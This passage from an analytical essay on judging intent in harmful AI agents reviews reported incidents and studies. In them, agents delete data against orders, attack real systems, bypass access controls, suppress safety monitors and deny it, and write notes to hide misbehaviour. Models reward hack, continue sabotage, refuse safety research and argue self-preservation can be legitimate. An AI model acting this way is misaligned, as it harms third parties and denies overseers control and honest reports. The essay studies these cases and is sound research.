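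It is less clear whether any of this amounts to malice. The harmful answers look malicious because they serve no task, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse rather than directed at a goal. But GPT-4o still answered most of the questions normally. It gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them in a format that resembled its training data, and Betley and colleagues could train models to misbehave only when a particular word appeared. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. A person's malice wouldn't usually disappear because a question was rephrased, so "character" may be the wrong word for this behaviour. It seems closer to a role that certain prompts bring out.

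Most of this evidence also consists of answers to questions, not actions by agents with tools. An investigator who suspected that the backup agent had a malicious character could check by giving it jobs in which harming customers achieves nothing. If the agent did those jobs well, it probably would not have a malicious character.

### Persistence that training rewarded

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as its designers intended, for instance by finding the answer key. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a model's exploitation of one flawed score can escalate into much worse behaviour, including hiding its intentions.

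Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large model on 80 automatically scored practice tasks in which they knew a model could cheat. In simulated security tests, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

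In one simulation, the model attacked an outside system even after describing it as real. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and stopped for ethical reasons. The model confirmed that the target appeared real and attacked anyway. A version of the model from before the reward-hacking training never made an unauthorized attack in these tests.

Qi and colleagues did not find the bad behaviour in other settings that would be expected from a model with a malicious character. The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no harmful way to earn a reward. They also found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the task. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. Training seems to have given it the goal of getting a high score, and it then chose harmful means to reach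 that goal, so rewarded persistence and instrumental reasoning both help explain its behaviour.

This pattern makes such a model hard to detect. An evaluator who discusses ethics with it or tests it for self-preservation may find nothing wrong. The backup agent could likewise be helpful to customers and become destructive only when it has both a deadline and a measurable target.

Qi and colleagues used real environments but deliberately chose bad ones, and another language model simulated the results of every action in the security tests. Their experiment shows that a lot of reward hacking can lead to serious harm, but not how much an ordinary training run contributes to it. However, Anthropic had met similar problems in its normal work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview,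 which had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. During a later pause, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

Anthropic also ran several of its public models through the simulated security tests, and none behaved as badly as the deliberately trained one. Anthropic attributes this to its efforts to find and fix flawed training environments. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and it says cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

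A model might also behave *well* only because it expects a reward for doing so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to measure this. They make two copies of a model and train each on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain style of code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

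Grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when the other authority prefers it)

Suppose the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points, so the model tends to follow the grader's preference. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the preference of OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap. Teaching a model only that the grader likes the style wouldn't be enough, because the model might infer that users like it too.

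Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap grew during training. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed fairly close to zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. As a check, they tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to reward hack less thoroughly.

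Honesty showed the same dependence. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool that it needs to complete its task. What the model had learned about the grader affected its honesty far more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. Two agents can therefore keep the same promise for different reasons, and an observer who judges them by their conduct can't tell which one would break it if the scoring changed.

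### Errors that serve no goal

Some harm may have no reason behind it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of what models get wrong is consistent and how much is random. They borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

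An experimenter could run the backup task ten times, scoring each run 1 if the agent destroys the customer's data and 0 if it doesn't. The right score is always 0. An agent that destroys the data every time has an average score of 1, so its squared bias is 1, and its variance and error-incoherence are both 0.

Another agent destroys the data in two of the ten runs, so its average is 0.2 and its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04. Eight runs are 0.2 away from the average and two are 0.8 away, which makes the variance (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. The total error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, and the error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. This agent does much less harm, but its errors are much less consistent.

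Hägele and colleagues tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, although about as accurate on average, so the extra time that hard questions take could explain only some of this pattern.

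Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected. An agent usually can't do this with its actions, because it can't repeat an action such as deleting a folder and average the results. Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI failures will often look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

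That conclusion needs care because error-incoherence measures consistency between runs, not purpose within a run. When the score is simply harm or no harm, as in the backup example, error-incoherence equals 1 minus the rate of harm. Harm that occurs in fewer than half the runs therefore counts as mostly variance, even if the agent searched carefully for the second copy each time. In Anthropic's simulated replication of a 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which would give error-incoherence of about 0.2 and 0.7. The newer models attacked less often, but it would be odd to conclude from this that their attacks were less purposeful.

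Hägele and colleagues mostly measured whether models got the right answer or passed software tests, and they did only a preliminary study of open-ended safety answers. They also state that their tasks involved little reward misspecification, where training rewards the wrong thing. If training did reward the wrong thing, they expect consistent bias would increasingly dominate as models improved. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Qi and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded the wrong thing. An investigator studying the backup agent would need to rerun the task and examine what happened in the runs that went wrong. Random error should produce different mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder or stopping halfway, rather than the same search for a second copy each time.

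### Sabotage tests on newer models

The blackmail and shutdown experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. UK AISI has since tested newer models for a different kind of harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside an AI company. The models worked on tasks such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself, and could secretly do the work badly. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, and how independently the model worked. To control for self-preservation, they also varied whether the research would change the model itself or a different one.

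The study found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people read a sample of them and found only false alarms. Usually the model had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one. Without that human check, the study might have reported a low but alarming rate of sabotage.

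Two of the Claude models often refused openly to do the work. They sometimes argued that self-preservation was legitimate in certain circumstances, or that an AI shouldn't help to train itself. But the overall refusal rate depended on the purpose of the research, not on whether it threatened the model itself. This is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive, and the refusals weren't scheming, since the models made them openly.

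UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* extended the tests to 297 scenarios and four later models: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. None sabotaged research unprompted. This result can't be compared directly with the 2025 blackmail rates, because the blackmail scenario closed off other options, while a model in these tests could do the job or decline it.

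The institute also gave each model a record of work, presented as its own, in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, but Opus 4.7 never did. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its visible output did not match its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI is unsure why.

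These figures don't clearly support any one explanation. The model may have adopted the goal it found in the record, or carried on in the role the record set up, like the actor in Summerfield and colleagues' comparison. Opus 4.7's result shows that a model doesn't have to continue in either case. The question also matters in practice, since companies increasingly have agents take over work that other agents started.

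The clean results are weaker evidence because models can recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. When asked, all four later models could reliably distinguish the sabotage tests from real use. Among the earlier models, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

Souly and colleagues tried to find out how models recognize tests. When they ran ordinary coding tasks through their test software, models could hardly tell the results from real use, and the best was right only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognize as tests, often because the subject was so sensitive. They argue that this matters less if real work on the same subject would make the model equally suspicious, because it would then behave the same way in both. But they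 acknowledge that their tests could entirely miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

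## How victims, companies and the press have described harm by AI agents

When an AI agent harms someone outside a laboratory, the first explanations come from the victim, the companies involved and reporters. Researchers can rerun a test with one fact changed, but these observers have only a single run of events to go on, and often the agent's own account of it. Their descriptions show how people attribute intent when no experimenter has told them what the agent knew. Four cues recur in these descriptions: an apology, a human victim, persistence after a block or a doubt, and concealment.

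### An apology read as a confession

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted his live database, despite his order to freeze all changes. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". He wrote that Replit "goes rogue" and accused the agent of inventing data to hide the deletion. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the agent's apology in its headline.

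There is good evidence that the agent deleted the database against an explicit order. The evidence that it panicked is its own reply to an accusation. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had asked whether it deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze. A language model will probably answer a question like that with contrition whatever happened. If agents apologise equally often after knowing and accidental deletions, an investigator can't use an apology to tell which kind this was. A person who panicked can also remember panicking, while an agent questioned later may just be composing a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, as an outsider could.

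The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes, and according to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried a rollback and got his data back. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the agent's claim as fact. One could see the false claim as part of a cover-up only if the agent knew about the rollback feature, and an agent that didn't know about it would have written the same thing.

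The rest of the evidence for a cover-up is also mixed. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent "fabricated data to cover up the error". But Tom's Hardware lists invented data among Lemkin's complaints from before the deletion, so at least some of the fabrication can't have been meant to hide the deletion.

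Lemkin sometimes treated the agent as a culprit, but he also wrote that he understood Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it "should never be possible". His statement describes a faulty product and would be true whatever the agent intended.

### A victim with a name

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, refused the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new code. The agent then published a blog post that named him and, as 404 Media reported, accused him of "gatekeeping". Willison (2026) described the dispute as it unfolded.

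In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code, which is an accusation of instrumental harm. The Casualty Actuarial Society later called the post "retribution", which suggests that the agent wanted to hurt him for refusing. If the refusal were final, an agent that only wanted its code accepted would have no reason to attack, but a vengeful one would. It would be hard to test this now because the agent's operator had switched between models from several companies, and the agent could edit the file that defined its personality.

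The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack and called the project a "social experiment". The operator said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work, and had usually answered its messages with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, though the denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

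The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let anyone "bully or intimidate" it, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instructions to attack anyone. The agent may have been acting out a combative character, though someone who read only the blog post might infer a grudge. The operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared in the file, so the agent may have written them itself.

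Shambaugh, the victim, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The timing supported the first possibility. The code change, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts came too fast for a person to have written them by hand. The evidence against it was that the operator could not be verified, had left the agent running for six days after the attack, and provided no activity logs. The odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, but he set out the evidence for each possibility.

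He also made better use of an apology than Replit's critics did, by treating it as evidence about the human operator. Someone using the agent to provoke people would be less likely to have it apologise. This inference is uncertain, because the operator had told the agent to "act more professional" after the complaints began, which may have prompted the apology.

Shambaugh thinks exactly how autonomous the agent was makes little difference to the public, because harassment of this kind is now easy whether or not a person directs it. One of his readers objected that it matters a great deal who did it. The reader is right when it comes to assigning blame, because an operator who ordered the attack acted purposely, while one who set up a combative agent and ignored it was reckless or negligent at most.

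Readers also disagreed about who had done wrong. In an earlier post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to the agent's post rather than his. Many people apparently accepted the first account they read, though readers of the two posts may also have differed in other ways.

### Carrying on after a block or a doubt

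In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who announced in September that the agent had "infiltrated" a government website and accessed public and non-public files, but was not believed to have reached personal information. According to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, the agent bypassed the portal's access controls.

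"Infiltrated" suggests stealth, but a bypassed control shows only that the agent encountered a barrier and continued past it, not how the agent interpreted the barrier. Albanese criticized OpenAI most harshly, saying it had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

OpenAI has published a case that looks similar. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a "highly persistent" internal model that got around a block on a government website in June and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In its chain of thought, the model questioned several times whether this was "ethical" before going ahead. OpenAI did not name the website, so attributing this reasoning to the Medicare agent would be a guess.

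If an agent writes down a doubt about an action and continues anyway, that is stronger evidence of intent than if it had written no doubt, because the objection had come up. In another June case, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. It first questioned in writing whether it had permission, then wrote that it could use the wallet because it had found the details in public. Later it returned to whether this was ethical and described the funds as "effectively abandoned". Morissette, who took spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, offered the same excuse. But the model had also written that the funds "could be stolen anytime", which makes sense only if they still belonged to somebody.

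Training may explain some of this persistence. The automated grader in the hospital-data case marked some of the model's answers correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the following month's break-in at Hugging Face. Bengio argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the model anyway, which makes the cheating more likely next time.

### Concealment and the word "lied"

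In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring during routine engineering work. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a researcher had told the first agent not to post in Slack, a workplace chat service, while searching it. The agent initially decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed. The first agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed.

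The other agent was copying a piece of software infrastructure from an example. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it gave the job to a subagent in looser wording, and both it and the subagent took that wording as permission to drop the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

OpenAI wrote that one of its agents "falsely claimed" not to have removed the monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The headlines of TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails, and then lied* and Collins's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (2026) attributed a lie to "agents" in the plural, although only one agent had made the denial. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story, reported only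 what the agents did.

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. The agent plausibly did believe this, since it had read the looser wording as permission to drop the monitor. But the subagent made the change, so an investigator would want to check what the first agent had been told about the result.

OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation". Over-persistence fits the removal of the monitor better than the denial, because removing the monitor made the copy match the example, whereas the agent had already finished the work when it denied the removal. A model might have learned to deny faults because users then accept its work, though a habit of deceiving users would hardly be benign. OpenAI plans to run paired tests, resample the agents from the same point and examine their internal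 activity to find out whether they misunderstood the purpose of monitoring or tended to evade it.

An earlier case is stronger evidence of concealment. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a model in training left notes for its future self, including "Be transparent only if asked". According to OpenAI, the notes were meant to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. Confusion is a poor explanation for a written policy of saying less, though it might explain a false answer.

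### The same events under different headlines

OpenAI released the case of the notes in September with five others. Every outlet was covering the same disclosure, so differences between their headlines reflect editors' choices more than the facts. The word "rogue" appeared in the headlines of both Forlini's article and Kobie (2026), *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) continued "Models Hid Mistakes, Broke Rules". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) was neutral, and CBS News kept OpenAI's own phrase in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. "Rogue" is a poor description of some of the six cases. In one, a model solved a problem correctly but made up a citation because its instructions required one and it had no web page to cite.

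The gap was wider in coverage of the British security test in which agents attacked real people's software. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, called this "unsanctioned agent behaviour", which means that the agents lacked permission and implies nothing about their beliefs. The institute left open how far the main agent had believed it was in a fictional test. The headline on Stokel-Walker's article included the words "a heap of deception".

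In that article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that the phrase "going rogue" can obscure human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies in effect that the agents repeatedly chose methods their operators hadn't authorised, and that several developers have failed to train this behaviour out of their models despite strong incentives to do so. Mitchell and Hobbhahn are answering different questions, because a person can be at fault for the set-up while the model has a disposition that will cause trouble elsewhere.

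AISI called the behaviours "potentially deceptive" in one passage but wrote less cautiously in another that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". It was also more confident about the agent's purpose than about its beliefs. That difference is defensible, because dozens of steps towards one goal are good evidence of the goal. They are weaker evidence of the agent's beliefs, since it could take the same steps whether it thought its targets were real or simulated.

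In October, after further research on the incident, Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) added in its headline that the attack went on "Even When Tests Flagged the Risk to Real People". Showing no mercy implies recognising a victim, but the article reports that the model often reasoned as though its targets were simulated. It also explains that researchers had asked the model about harm in separate tests, so not every trial involved a warning followed by an attack. Someone who read only the headline would picture an agent much like Knobe's chairman, who hears about the harm in advance and doesn't care.

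### What each party gains from its reading

A developer benefits if people attribute harm to excessive diligence rather than hostility, because excessive diligence sounds easier to fix. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote in a statement quoted by Paubox that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving a test. DW reported that OpenAI had said in the same disclosure that its models "went rogue", though the company's quoted words were "unprecedented cyber incident".

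OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, since its disclosure framework is voluntary. According to Fortune (2026), the company didn't confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki site until Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. OpenAI's admission that it couldn't explain the October cases deserves more trust than its suggestion that they were benign, because the admission didn't serve its interests.

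The matplotlib agent's operator had the opposite incentive to a developer, because the more independent the agent seemed, the less the operator appeared to have done. AISI had an interest in stressing what the agents did on their own, since it had deliberately given them internet access and misconfigured some of the tasks, but it disclosed both facts. Hobbhahn's company studies scheming, so it gains if people take the subject seriously. These interests don't make any of the readings false, but they are a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

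### What a collection of cases cannot show

These cases became public because somebody noticed them and had a reason to publish. The press seldom covers an agent that considers a forbidden step but doesn't take it, so nobody can work out from the published cases how often doubts or warnings fail. By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases but not the number of runs they came from. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but those agents had open internet access and no cyber safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

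The accounts aren't independent. Much of the coverage of Replit rests on what Lemkin posted, so ten articles that repeat "panicked" are still one piece of evidence. Coverage can also introduce new errors. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the matplotlib dispute because it contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up.

The cases cannot show which cue leads people to see intent, because the cues tend to occur together. The main agent in the British test persisted, concealed what it had done and targeted a real person, and any of these might explain the word "rogue". Editors may also have chosen the word to attract readers, without believing that the agent had rebelled. Experiments on blame have separated some cues by changing one detail of a story at a time. Researchers could do the same here by showing people accounts of the Replit deletion with and without the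 apology.

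## Investigations of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could investigate the security incidents of summer 2026 more thoroughly than reporters and victims usually can, because they had the full records and could restart the same models partway through. Their findings led Anthropic to withdraw an explanation it had published six weeks earlier.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

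The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents, found in a search of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations.

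Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it. The model then used one security company's leaked credentials to get into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application when it could no longer reach its assigned target.

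Anthropic had told all three models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In July, it said they attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise, a belief it considered arguably reasonable. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. This explanation largely cleared the models, though Opus 4.7 looked worst because only it kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real. The research model, the newest of the three, looked best because it stopped on its own. Anthropic saw some reason for optimism in that pattern but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. CyberScoop reported the same ranking.

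By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In its full assessment of 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. This definition of recklessness is broader than the legal one because it doesn't require awareness of the risk.

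The ranking also changed, with Mythos 5 becoming the most worrying model. The research model's decision to stop began to look like luck, and Opus 4.7 turned out to take permission into account. The models' actions were the same ones Anthropic had described in July, but Anthropic had changed how it investigated them.

### Three methods and their limits

Anthropic's first method was to read each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. What a model writes can mislead an observer, however. Anthropic showed this with an automated monitor, a language model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the actions and their results. The monitor had apparently accepted Mythos 5's account of events, much as Anthropic did in July.

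The second method was to ask follow-up questions. Researchers cut the record at a chosen point, inserted a question as though a human had interrupted, and collected many answers. These answers are better evidence than the apology that Replit's agent wrote after deleting a database, because the researchers could question the model at the moment it was deciding. But "What's going on?" often got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?", and a pointed question can prompt the answer it seems to suggest.

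In the third method, resampling, researchers restarted the model from a point in the record, edited the evidence given to it, and measured how often it still took the harmful action. If a model writes that it is attacking only because the target is simulated, they can add signs that the target is real and see whether it stops. The edits may look unnatural, though, and another Claude model had to simulate the results of any further steps. The restarted model also starts with everything earlier in the record, so it may simply be continuing what is already there.

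Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since trusting what a model said had already led to a retraction. Resampling probably deserves more weight as evidence of belief, because it can show that a stated belief has no effect on what the model does. Language models graded most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

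(Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, which gave weak hints that some of their statements were more confident than they should have been.)

### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

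Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized the evidence that it was acting on a real system. It showed fresh copies of the model each result the original had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as simulated in 72% of cases and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

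The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question, while the original model had to raise the matter itself. The original had also been told that it had no internet access, so it had good reason to start out sceptical. But a sceptic should come round eventually. Suppose a model begins 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new result is twice as likely if the internet is real. After ten independent results, the odds that the internet is real are

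(1/99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3

or about 91%. Real results aren't fully independent, because a single very faithful replica would explain many of them at once. Mythos 5 could therefore have been slower to change its mind than this, but it moved in the opposite direction.

Mythos 5 was asked follow-up questions at different points in the record. Just after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero by the time the model published. Later, the software running the test condensed the record into a summary to save space, and the share rose to about 40%. The model's certainty may have depended partly on its own accumulated reasoning, some of which the summary left out.

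When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of cases it retracted this and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and when challenged, it lowered the figure to 1–2% instead of reconsidering the action. It also acknowledged harm more often when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer (27% against 13%), although Anthropic doesn't consider that effect large.

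The researchers resampled Mythos 5's runs from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, after adding realistic details to the evidence. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If believing in a simulation had made the attack acceptable to Mythos 5, that much doubt should have made it act less often.

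However, when the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Strong doubt that the host was simulated had not stopped it, so it behaved as if it were permitted to continue unless it had proof that the host was real.

Momentum may be part of the explanation. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. If the same applies to the company's backup agent, a rule about customer data at the top of its instructions might have had much less effect by the time the agent reached the folder.

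### A research model that investigated and got it wrong

The research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but gave far more serious thought to whether its environment was real. After its target shut down, it reasoned at length to test whether the internet it could reach was genuine. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica, then decided that some neighbouring computers belonged to other competitors in the exercise and attacked them.

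Some evidence, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that the model was on the real internet, while other evidence, such as implausibly fast replies, suggested that it was not. The model favoured the more convenient conclusion, that it was not. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, whereas a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time judged that 66% did. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

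Much later, the model recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. This behaviour had encouraged Anthropic in July. But when the researchers restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. The rate fell to 0% when they replaced the real name with an obviously fictitious one, and rose to 100% when they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

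How lucky the original outcome was depends on whether the model's decisions are independent of one another. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would have stopped within 130 actions is

1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 0.52

so it would probably have stopped before very long. If its decisions are strongly correlated, a model that carries on once may carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

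The model seems to have been reluctant. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, an option the real test had not offered, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been in a similar position in a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. It broke its own target by accident and tried to abort the task, but a faulty command kept it going. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. An observer who saw only the break-in would be unlikely to guess that the agent had been trying to quit.

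Unlike Mythos 5, the research model admitted its bias when questioned, fully in 60% of its answers and partly in the rest. These admissions are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem, because the question accused the model of explaining away inconvenient results. Mythos 5's refusal to admit bias under similar pressure is perhaps more informative, since language models tend to give in to such pressure.

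### Opus 4.7 and the assumption of permission

In four runs of the same exercise, Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag where it was supposed to look, came across the real company and attacked that instead. It never wrote that its target was simulated. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it wrote that it was looking at real users' data, and it also downloaded records and deleted an account.

When the researchers asked the agent whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also answered 75% of the time that it was authorized to be there. When asked what the system was, it gave the most weight (47% on average) to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers. Its only evidence of an arrangement was the matching name and the fact that it could reach the site.

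Resampling supports this account. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, and Opus 4.7 still acted against the site in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut that to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases were limited to reading. A firmer note from the operator stopped it completely. The model's behaviour depended on permission, as its answers implied, whereas Mythos 5's stated reason for attacking had little connection with what it did.

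In replays of the key moments, Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or authorization in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded in every answer that nobody had. It could evidently work this out when prompted, but that doesn't show that it knew during the attack.

### A comparison with legal states of mind

The comparison in this table is an interpretation of evidence from Anthropic and AISI, neither of which sorted the models into legal categories. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the models had states of mind to classify.

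| Model | What it said about the target | What stopped it | Nearest legal idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated, with early doubts | A flat statement that the host was real | Recklessness, with traces of wilful blindness |
| Research model | Simulated, after tests | A flat statement, and occasionally a real company's name | Mistake of fact, carelessly made |
| Opus 4.7 | Real | Signs that access was forbidden | Mistake about permission |

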